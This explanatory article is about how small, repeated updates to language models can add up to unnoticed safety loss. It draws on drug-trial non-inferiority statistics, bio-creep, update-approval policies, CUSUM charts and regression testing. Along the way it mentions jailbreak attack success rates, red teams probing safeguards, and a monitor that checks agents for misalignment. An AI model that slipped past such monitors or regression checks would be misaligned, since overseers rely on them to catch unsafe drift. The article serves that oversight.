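# Safety cases and cumulative drift across many small AI model updates

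## How AI models are updated and what a safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites have long written safety cases, usually for installations that change slowly. Researchers, governments and AI companies now want to use them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can change several times in a few months. Cumulative drift is a change in a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that builds up over several small updates. It is a problem for safety cases because developers usually compare an update with the version just before it, which can miss the total change across the series.

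### What changes after release

A language model consists of software and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The developer first pre-trains the model on a huge body of text, then post-trains it to act as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company begins post-training with examples of good answers. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and shipped five major updates to it over the next year, each with new post-training. Staff often tested many minor adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that, so a single update could contain many smaller ones. Updates have remained frequent, and OpenAI's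 *Model Release Notes* list changes to the "Instant" models in ChatGPT on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026, mostly to tone and style.

Developers also train smaller versions of a model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one at lower cost. OpenAI released a distilled "mini" alongside its voice model GPT-Realtime-2.1 in July 2026. Users can be given a smaller version without choosing it. From March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, which did not appear in the menu.

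Other updates leave the weights unchanged. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's personality more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Some updates add tools that let a model do more. Since September 2026, agents that customers build on OpenAI's platform have been able to operate a web browser. Others change the safeguards around a model. GPT-6 Astra, released that same month, came with a separate monitor that checks an agent's work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation.

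Changes to the serving software, which runs the model on the company's machines, are the least visible. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, and noted in its *Changelog* that "Model and model weights are unchanged." Such changes can still affect what a model does. On 25 September OpenAI fixed an image-handling fault that had degraded the vision of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In January it had reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings and, by mistake, on a third, "Extended". It restored the Extended setting on 4 February, after its users had spent more than three weeks with a model that reasoned for less time under the same name.

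### Snapshots and aliases

A customer who calls a model through an API names either a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, or an alias, which points to whichever snapshot the developer currently prefers. The model behind an alias can therefore change while the customer's code stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new models behind the alias "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. The alias's definition also changed, from the latest Instant model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers by August. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it swaps the model behind one of its "latest" aliases.

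A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for a dated snapshot, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6", from the next generation, is itself the snapshot. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends pinning a version and running one's own tests.

Pinning helps, but it does not freeze the whole system. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model name constant but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers (small models that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic can change. If a stable model starts to behave oddly, the company considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. Some of these changes are silent updates, meaning that nobody tells users or outside reviewers about them.

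### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues for using safety cases on the most capable general-purpose models, known as "frontier AI". In older industries, companies once showed that a system was safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the system as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues think this suits frontier AI because regulators cannot yet write reliable rules for such a fast-changing and poorly understood technology, and because a handful of developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. An explicit argument also lets a reader see what happens to the conclusion when one piece of evidence fails, which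 may be its most useful property for a model under constant revision. Buhl and colleagues concede that critics accuse safety cases of creating false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is the test results, expert judgements and records that support the claim. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

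Suppose a company runs a public chatbot that must not help anyone make a biological weapon. Its claim might read: "Version 1 of the chatbot, as offered in our app, gives no serious help to a person trying to make a biological weapon." The argument has two parts. First, the model lacks the knowledge to give serious help. Second, the model refuses such requests, and a separate filter blocks most of the harmful answers it still gives. The evidence includes a biology test score below a threshold that outside specialists set, the refusal rate on several hundred harmful requests, and the filter's catch rate on harmful answers. It also includes a report from a red team, testers whose job is to attack the system, who failed to get past the safeguards.

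Then the company updates the chatbot. What survives depends on what it changed:

| Update | Biology score | Refusal rate | Filter's catch rate | Red-team report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Lapses | Lapses | Doubtful: the answers have changed | Lapses |
| Distilled smaller model | Lapses | Lapses | Doubtful: the answers have changed | Lapses |
| New system prompt | Mostly holds | Lapses | Mostly holds | Lapses |
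| New web search tool | Lapses | Doubtful | Doubtful | Lapses |
| New filter | Holds | Holds | Lapses | Lapses |
| New serving software | Holds after a spot check | Holds after a spot check | Holds after a spot check | Holds after a spot check |

A change to any part can invalidate the red-team report, because the red team attacked all the parts in combination. The first row applies even to an update meant only to adjust tone, because a change to the weights can alter behaviour far from the task that prompted it, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains. Harmless training data does not prevent this. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which further training on benign material weakened a model's safety training. A company that retrained its chatbot to be friendlier could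 not assume that its refusal rate was unchanged just because the retraining did not target refusals.

Repeating everything after every update would be expensive. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the case to specify which changes it covers and which call for an updated case. Their illustrative sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the pre-training compute. If changes exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new case. The buffer catches gradual change only if somebody keeps a running total. For example, seven updates that each use 1.5% of the pre-training compute add up to 10.5%, which exceeds the limit.

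### Absolute and marginal claims

An absolute claim, like the chatbot's, is that total risk is below a stated level, whatever the earlier versions were like. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a system that poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year or more. Nobody can yet measure a chatbot's risk that finely, which is one reason developers turn to marginal claims. A marginal claim is that a new version adds little or no risk compared with some baseline. In a template from Lee and colleagues, system X "is at least as safe as the previous deployed version Y" on relevant benchmarks.

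Taken strictly, such claims would chain together. If version 2 is no worse than version 1, and version 3 is no worse than version 2, then version 3 is no worse than version 1. Tests cannot establish the strict claim, because they cover only a sample of requests and a model answers differently each time. A reviewer can conclude at most that any loss is smaller than some amount. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss against a comparison version that a reviewer will accept as "no worse". The reviewer accepts the update if Δ ≤ δ, where Δ is the increase in risk over the comparison version and δ is the margin. When δ is above zero, losses within the margin can add up, so a reviewer can accept every update as "no worse than the last version" even though the total increase in risk since the first version exceeds δ.

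In a worked example, Lee and colleagues compared two ways of scoring government tenders, one with two human reviewers and one with a human and an AI model, on 200 synthetic cases. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% for the human pair and 2.8% for the mixed pair. They compared the 2.8% with a limit of 5%, which is an absolute test because it caps the level of inconsistency. Their general formula for marginal claims instead caps the difference between the two systems. Under that formula, a successor with 7.8% inconsistency would pass when compared with the 2.8% system, and a later one with 12.8% would pass when compared with that successor.

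Comparison can still be a legitimate basis for a safety case. Safety cases for self-driving cars commonly aim to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, a baseline that does not shift when the manufacturer updates the software. Comparison becomes a problem when the baseline changes with the product or when nobody has assessed it. Lee and colleagues found that marginal claims in the literature frequently rely on a comparator without defining the comparator's own level of assurance.

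Other companies' products are a second baseline that changes over time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Google counts it in favour of a release if a rival's public model has already reached the same capability threshold with weaker protections. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Google's reasoning is sound for a single decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download, saying that a release adds little risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It also cautions that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm may follow, because users can later retrain the model. If several developers each use the others as their baseline, risk can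 rise across the industry without any of them having made an absolute claim.

### Capability, behaviour and the yardstick

Cumulative drift can affect three things. One is dangerous capability, which tends to rise because developers want each version to be more useful, and skill in biology or programming also helps attackers. Higher capability raises risk even when the safeguards don't change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to show that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still talk a model out of its refusals. A flat refusal rate over five versions is therefore weak reassurance if the biology score has risen.

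A new generation of a model can behave less safely than the last, though the record is mixed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive generations in four model families by attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that draw a harmful answer. The rate rose by 8% for the GPT models and 10% for the Claude models, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude was still the least harmful family overall, and Pixtral the most harmful. Within the GPT family, attacks that combined text with images succeeded 18% more often and text-only attacks 4% less often, so a company that tested only text would have recorded an improvement.

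The tests and thresholds can also drift. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve successive revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks, the policies that set capability thresholds and promise evaluations. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, but the shift towards weaker commitments is large.

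The standard used to judge a model can also change without anyone loosening it. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, at least four times between September 2025 and August 2026, partly to add protections for teenagers. The first of those revisions replaced the old style of refusal with "safe completion", which is meant to give more helpful answers near safety boundaries. A test that counts refusals would show a drop after that change even if the model had become no more dangerous. To find out whether the model or the standard changed, a developer has to run the old test on the new model and the new test on the old model, so it has to keep the old test and the old model.

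## Theory: how small permitted changes add up

Medical statisticians studied this problem long before AI developers faced it. When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, doctors usually cannot ethically give trial patients a placebo, so a company tests its new drug against the existing one. In this kind of test, called a non-inferiority trial, the company has to show only that the new drug, which may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, is not much worse. A developer who releases an update because it is no worse than the last version makes the same kind of argument.

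### The non-inferiority test

D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, state the test as a choice between two hypotheses. C is the success rate of the existing treatment, T that of the new one and M the non-inferiority margin:

- Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M (the new treatment is unacceptably worse).
- Alternative hypothesis: C − T < M (any loss is smaller than the margin).

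The reviewer starts from the null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data rule it out. The reviewer calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the new treatment passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A treatment that is worse by exactly the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing. The agency also applies the test to side effects, which is closer to the chatbot case. It wants companies to set the margin before the trial, because a company that sets it afterwards can hardly prove that it didn't choose it to suit the results.

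Suppose a chatbot gives safe answers to 98.0% of 1,000 test prompts, and its successor to 97.2%. The measured loss is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 2.1. The update passes with a margin of 3 points but fails with a margin of 1 point, because a test of 1,000 prompts is too small to rule out a loss of 2 points.

With 50,000 prompts and the same scores, the interval shrinks to a loss of between 0.6 and just under 1.0 points. The update now passes at the 1-point margin, even though the data show that it is worse. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, describes this apparent paradox for a planned trial of the painkiller celecoxib. "Non-inferior" can mean merely "not unacceptably worse". A larger test measures a loss more precisely, but a loss within the margin is still allowed.

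The permitted losses then add up. Let S₀ be the original version's safety score and S₁ to Sₙ the scores of its successors. A correct approval against the previous version guarantees only that the latest loss is at most δ, the margin. Adding up n of these guarantees cancels the scores in between and leaves

S₀ − Sₙ ≤ n × δ

If a reviewer compares each version only with the one before it, ten approvals with a margin of 1 point can permit a total loss of 10 points, even if every verdict is correct. If the reviewer compares each version with the original instead, the limit stays at 1 point however many versions follow.

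### Ten small losses

A hypothetical model gives safe answers to 98.0% of prompts and loses 0.8 percentage points at each of ten releases, ending at 90.0%. Its share of unsafe answers rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%. The developer tests every version on 1,000 independent prompts and looks for a statistically significant loss. This check is looser than a non-inferiority test because a small test can easily miss a real loss.

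The check divides the measured loss by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the difference:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/1,000 + p₂(1 − p₂)/1,000]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the safe-answer rates of the earlier and the later version. By convention, a loss counts as significant when z exceeds 1.96. For the first release, the formula gives 0.008 / 0.00684, or about 1.17.

| Release | Safe answers | z against previous version | z against original |
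|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 96.4% | 1.02 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 95.6% | 0.91 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 94.0% | 0.78 | 4.59 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.64 |

No single step reaches the cut-off. Later steps are even harder to detect than the first, because scores vary more by chance as they fall further below 100%. Comparing each release with the original version reveals the loss at the second release.

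These values assume that each measured rate equals the true one, and real results will scatter around them. Each comparison with the previous version has a 9% to 22% chance of crossing the 1.96 cut-off, so over ten releases the developer would probably get at least one alarm. But a rerun of the same comparison would probably fall below the cut-off, and the developer could reasonably attribute the alarm to chance. The comparison with the original version has a 58% chance of crossing the cut-off at the second release and a 97% chance at the fourth.

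The developer could find the loss using data it already has. If each version is scored once on the same unchanged test, the ten changes in score add up exactly to the difference between the first score and the last. The developer misses the drift only because it sets each result aside once the update has passed.

Capability can build up in the same way, except that it tends to multiply. Suppose a developer's policy requires a full assessment when some measure of capability, such as the length of task a model can complete, has grown fourfold, and each release multiplies that measure by 1.5. No release comes near the trigger when compared with its predecessor, but growth since the last fully assessed model is 1.5 times, then 2.25, 3.38 and 5.06, so the fourth release triggers an assessment. A developer who compared each release only with the previous one would reach the tenth release at about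 58 times the assessed level without triggering an assessment. Even with the right comparison, the fourth release overshoots the trigger by about a quarter, so the developer has to check before release and leave a margin for the growth in a typical release.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can happen when a slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial and then becomes the comparator for the next one. D'Agostino and colleagues discussed this concern as early as 2003.

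Fleming illustrates how much the margin matters with a hypothetical standard antibiotic that cures 80% of patients and a margin of 15 points. A trial with 300 patients can pass a new drug whose measured cure rate is 5.9 points lower. The same trial has an 18% chance of passing a drug that is truly 10 points worse, which would leave 30% of patients uncured instead of 20%. Fleming thinks two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective drugs to market.

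His main example is a chain of antifungal drugs. The first was approved in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. The second had the same success rate as the first, 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second. In 2001 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found this evidence inadequate. With a margin of 15 or 20 percentage points, voriconazole would have passed and could have become the comparator for a fourth drug. The committee stopped the chain, so the example shows the risk of bio-creep, not an actual case of it. Because the first drug's own benefit was uncertain, the later drugs could all have been found "no worse" than their predecessors without being shown to work.

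### Approval policies for software updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied the idea to software that changes after approval. The FDA had just proposed letting companies update diagnostic software under a protocol agreed in advance. According to *AEGIS*, that plan became formal guidance in August 2025. Feng and colleagues asked what such a protocol should contain.

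In their model, a company proposes one new version of its software at each time step, and an automatic policy approves or refuses it using data from new patients. The software classifies people as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A new version is acceptable if it is non-inferior on both measures, with a margin of 5 percentage points, and better on at least one.

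Feng and colleagues compared six policies, two of which limit a defined rate of error. One such rate, the Bad Approval Count (BAC), is the expected number of bad approvals in a window of recent time steps. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved earlier, so a slow decline counts as an error even when every step is acceptable. The BAC policy kept this number at or below 0.2 in a window of 15 steps.

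The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR) are more forgiving towards a company whose product keeps improving. An approved version becomes a benchmark if it proves superior to the previous benchmark. The two ratios are:

- Bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)
- Bad benchmark ratio = bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks)

Feng and colleagues divide by the number of benchmarks because a company could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other. The BABR policy calculates each of its two ratios as the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator, and keeps both at or below 0.2.

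They ran each policy 50 times in several scenarios:

- **Gradual decline** (200 steps): each proposal is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures take turns. Every update brings a real improvement, yet after two updates both measures have fallen by 1.25 points.
- **Rise and fall** (100 steps): proposals improve for 15 steps, then worsen and improve in alternating runs of ten.
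- **Retraining** (40 steps): the company retrains the same model on a growing body of data.
- **Large gains** (20 steps): each proposal is 4 points better than the current version on both measures.

The table gives sensitivity in per cent. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | What it approves | Decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Retraining: average over run | Large gains: average over run |
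|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Everything | Not shown | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Reset | Versions acceptable against the last approved one | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | Versions acceptable against the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| BAC | Versions acceptable against all approved ones, within an error limit | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | As BAC, with credit for proven improvements | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |
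| Fixed | Only the original | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

In the gradual-decline scenario, Reset ended up with about ten approved versions, counting the original, and lost roughly 7 points on each measure. The policies with a longer lookback lost about 1 point. The scenario is artificial because few companies would propose 200 declining versions in a row, but it confirms that requiring an improvement on some measure does not prevent an overall decline.

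### When the baseline goes stale

In the rise-and-fall scenario, the Baseline policy, which compares each candidate only with the original, approved 43 versions and finished about 5 points below Reset. Once the product had become much better than the original, it could get worse and still pass. The BAC policy avoided both failures by comparing each candidate with every approved version. An AI developer could get much of the same protection by comparing each update with the original and with the best version since.

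A baseline can also become outdated because the world has changed. Fleming gives the example of the antibiotic vancomycin. If resistant bacteria have spread since the original trials, a new drug may match vancomycin only because neither works. Old jailbreak prompts, written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, can mislead in a similar way. If every recent version blocks them, they no longer show whether the versions differ in handling new attacks.

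The European Medicines Agency warns that trials unable to detect real differences between treatments are more likely to produce a false finding of non-inferiority. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A chatbot's output filter could have a comparable effect. If it blocks most harmful answers from both versions of a model, a test of the whole system will show little difference between a version that refuses well and one that refuses badly, so the developer would also have to test the models with the filter off.

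Several medical proposals address the moving comparator. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention drugs, recommends tying margins at least partly to the placebo-controlled trials of the original drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the chain of comparisons by testing treatments of different lengths in a single trial. AI developers can avoid the chain more easily than drug companies, because a developer who has kept the old models can run all of them on the current test.

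Feng and colleagues' policies fail when the relative merits of versions keep changing. In one simulation, the BAC policy approved some updates that looked better at certain moments but were worse on average. It finished at 63.3% sensitivity, compared with 77.3% for the unchanged original. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) responded with a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. The software can also abstain from making a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If conditions shift gradually, the average risk never exceeds this penalty plus a margin. The limit is absolute because the penalty is the same for every version.

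### Correcting for repeated tests

Each extra test adds another chance of error. An update that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing one test, so a developer that proposes ten such updates has a 22% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.975¹⁰). False alarms also accumulate when a developer repeatedly compares an unchanged model with the original.

The simplest correction uses the union bound, under which the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. Dividing the permitted error by the number of tests therefore keeps the total within the limit. In the ten-release example, a total false-alarm rate of 2.5% leaves 0.25% for each test, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.81. The second release, at 2.17, no longer triggers an alarm, but the third does, at 3.06. The correction thus delays the alarm by one release, during which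 safety falls by another 0.8 points.

Feng and colleagues use more efficient methods, which treat the permitted error, α, as a budget. Alpha-spending divides the budget for one update among several looks at the data as they come in. Alpha-investing manages a budget across many updates. The policy spends some of the budget when it starts testing an update and recovers that amount when the test drops out of the window. Under BABR, the budget grows with each new benchmark. Without a window, the BAC policy would never recover what it spent, and eventually it could approve almost nothing.

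A gate-keeping policy tests an update against each approved version in turn, starting with the oldest, and stops if the update fails. Each test can use the full error level because a bad update can gain approval only by passing the test against the first version against which it is unacceptable, and that test already keeps the chance of this within the limit.

Even so, stricter control delays good updates. A budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 15 updates leaves about 0.013 for each, whereas Reset uses 0.05 every time. In the large-gains scenario, the BAC policy approved 4 versions while Blind approved 19, and BAC's average sensitivity was 3.7 points lower. The final versions were almost equally good, at about 80%, so the loss came from the delay. (Feng and colleagues mention a 4% gap between the final BABR and Reset versions in their text, but their table lists both at 80.2%.) In the retraining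 scenario, BAC's average sensitivity was almost 10 points below Blind's. Feng and colleagues describe the overall sacrifice as modest, but a 10-point loss matters a lot to the patients whose illness the older version misses. Delay also matters for a chatbot if the update fixes a safety fault.

They also concede that no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices. They suggest a comprehensive expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

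### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart pools evidence from successive versions. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. For the chatbot in the example, it would work as follows:

1. Set a target from the reference version: 20 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts.
2. Choose an allowance, usually half the rise that is worth detecting. To detect a rise of 8 unsafe answers, the allowance is 4.
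3. After each release, take the number of unsafe answers, subtract the target and the allowance, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a chosen limit, here 15.

As a formula, with xₜ for the number of unsafe answers at release t:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 20 − 4)

In the ten-release example, the first two releases average 28 and 36 unsafe answers. The total rises to 4 and then to 16, which triggers an alarm at the second release. A direct comparison with the original would work equally well here.

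The chart is more useful when a model becomes slightly less safe once and then stays at that level. Suppose it drops to 97.2% safe answers at the first release and never changes again. Every comparison with the original then has an expected z of 1.17, below the cut-off. On the chart, each release adds 4 on average, so the total reaches about 16 by the fourth release, which is around when the alarm comes. If the model has not changed, each release subtracts 4 on average and the total keeps returning to zero. With these settings, a false alarm would come less than once in a thousand releases on average. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer, but the chart would take longer to detect real losses.

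The target must be accurate and stay fixed. A reference version with a true rate of 20 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts could easily produce 15 or 25 in a single test of that size, and that error would distort every later total. The developer should therefore test the reference version on many more prompts than its successors. If the developer reset the target to the latest score after every release, the alarm in the ten-release example would come at the fourth release instead of the second, and with an allowance of 8 it would typically never come.

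### Whether losses cancel out

Updates can also make a model safer, and gains may offset losses. If the changes are independent and average zero, with a typical size of σ, the typical total after n releases is σ × √n. Ten changes of about 0.8 points would leave the model about 2.5 points above or below where it started, whereas ten losses of that size would add up to 8 points.

Simulated drug trials offer some support for this more hopeful view. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials, one against a placebo and ten against an existing drug, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. A new drug had to keep at least half of the existing drug's benefit. In the setting they describe in most detail, new drugs were on average somewhat weaker than the first, but an ineffective drug was ever approved in only 0.6% of the series.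 The quality of the standard drug mostly fluctuated rather than falling steadily.

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, found results for 63 registered trials, in which the new treatments did slightly better than the old ones on average. But the average can hide individual failures. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, studied the margins of 174 real trials. If 69% of the new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, as they assumed, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56% chance of being worse. The result depends heavily on that assumption, but it suggests that common margins screen out only some of the losses.

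Everson-Stewart and Emerson also found conditions in which bio-creep was common. When the share of patients who could benefit from the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 16.3% of the series. Larger trials helped less than before. In series where an ineffective drug was later approved, the first trial had typically overestimated the first drug's benefit by more than usual, which made it easier for weak successors to pass.

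The source of the new drugs also mattered. In one setting with the same falling share of patients, no series approved an ineffective drug when candidates came from a fixed pool. When the average candidate was instead slightly worse than the current standard drug, 23% of the series approved an ineffective one, even with the correct statistical method. AI updates are more like the second case, because developers often build a new version by further training the current one, and the new version can inherit whatever the current one has lost. Capability, which developers raise on purpose, is even less likely to return to its starting level.

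## Regression tests and experiments on repeated training

The calculations so far took each version's safety score as given. A developer gets that score from a regression test, which is repeated on each new version to check that what worked before still works. In ordinary software, such a test usually gives the same result every time, and one failure means a bug. A language model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, so a single answer is weak evidence.

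### Building the test

Developers start by choosing a set of prompts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen set that covers the product's main uses and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, prompt templates or underlying documents change. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) also says that developers may add cases but never remove them, so that nobody can quietly drop a test that a new version fails.

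The drawback is that a faulty test stays forever. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) studies AI agents that revise their own skills. In one experiment, researchers deliberately recorded faulty outputs of 60 skills as correct, and the resulting tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. When the system could retire suspect tests, it blocked only 8%, and the rate of missed regressions rose by one percentage point.

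A frozen prompt set also rewards success on its exact wording. In the same work, updates that had to reproduce stored outputs exactly did 26.2 points worse on hidden, reworded versions of the test inputs, compared with a loss of 5.8 points under a method that checked more general properties of the output. Developers should therefore hide some reworded prompts from the people who train the model.

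The next choice is how often to repeat each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers per prompt from the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A single answer matched the majority verdict of the 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and it took three answers to reach 95%. But a majority verdict is lenient for safety, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer 8 times out of 20 still counts as safe. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* instead repeats each prompt three to five times and requires every repeat to pass. A model that answers a prompt unsafely with probability p still passes k repeats with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 77% for p = 5% and k = 5.

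Detecting rare failures takes far more repeats. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that tried each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any special attack. By a rough manual count, about 42% of the requests succeeded at least once, although few succeeded on a single try.

Another language model usually then grades the answers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed between identical runs, even with random sampling switched off. This can happen because rounding errors depend on which other requests the computer is handling at the same time, and one changed word can change the rest of an answer. The changed verdicts nearly cancelled out in the average, but a new grader could shift the average, so a developer who replaces the grader also has to regrade the stored answers of earlier versions.

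Finally, the developer needs a rule for what counts as passing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires a 100% pass rate on safety rules and a threshold such as 95% on quality, with results reported separately for each scenario. The 100% requirement doesn't depend on how the previous version scored, but it only works for small prompt sets. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers on average has less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000 prompts, repeated five times each, without a failure. For large sets, developers need to compare versions statistically.

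### Flips that the average hides

Suppose two versions of a chatbot each give safe answers to 950 of the same 1,000 prompts. The average has not changed, but individual answers have:

| Prompts | Safe before | Safe after | Safe → unsafe | Unsafe → safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (200) | 192 | 183 | 10 | 1 |
| All others (800) | 758 | 767 | 9 | 18 |
| Total (1,000) | 950 | 950 | 19 | 19 |

A negative flip is a change from safe to unsafe. Here, gains on other subjects offset a loss in biology, which may be the subject that matters most.

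A paired test compares the two versions prompt by prompt. The best known is McNemar's test, from 1947, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted to language models. It ignores every prompt on which the versions agree. Let b be the number of negative flips and c the number of flips the other way. If the versions are equally safe, each flip is like a coin toss, so the chance of at least b negative flips is

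p = Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed from i = b to i = b + c

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i flips out of b + c. For biology, this is the chance of at least 10 heads in 11 tosses, or 0.6%. A comparison of the two averages with the formula from the theory section gives z = 1.87, just short of the 1.96 cut-off. Pairing helps because it removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. Across 40 pairs of models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many test items as an unpaired one.

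Pairing could also help detect the small losses in the ten-release example. The first release's score fell from 98.0% to 97.2% on 1,000 prompts, too little for the unpaired test to detect. Suppose the developer had used the same prompts for both versions, and ten answers had become unsafe while two became safe. McNemar's test would then give p = 1.9% and flag the update. If 20 answers had become unsafe and 12 had become safe, the net loss would be the same, but p would be 11% and the update would pass.

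McNemar's test detects an imbalance between the two kinds of flip. It detects none for the chatbot as a whole, where 19 flips went each way, so the developer also has to test each subject separately. Kübler and colleagues suggest picking the subject with the largest imbalance and simulating how large the largest imbalance would be by chance, which corrects for having picked the worst subject. In their experiments, one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B passed a pooled test of all subjects (p = 21%) but failed this test (p = 1.4%).

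The number of flips alone is weak evidence that a model has become worse. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, or served it with different hardware or software, 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores flipped. Two compressed versions had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second was measurably less accurate, by 0.79 points on about 25,000 questions. A developer can run the reference version twice to learn its normal flip rate, then repeat the prompts whose answers became unsafe to see which flips persist.

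Kübler and colleagues propose saving money by dropping questions whose scores never flip. In one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions gave the same result in all ten trial runs. Dropping such questions makes sense for a single comparison but is risky over a series of updates, because a later version may fail a prompt that every earlier version handled safely.

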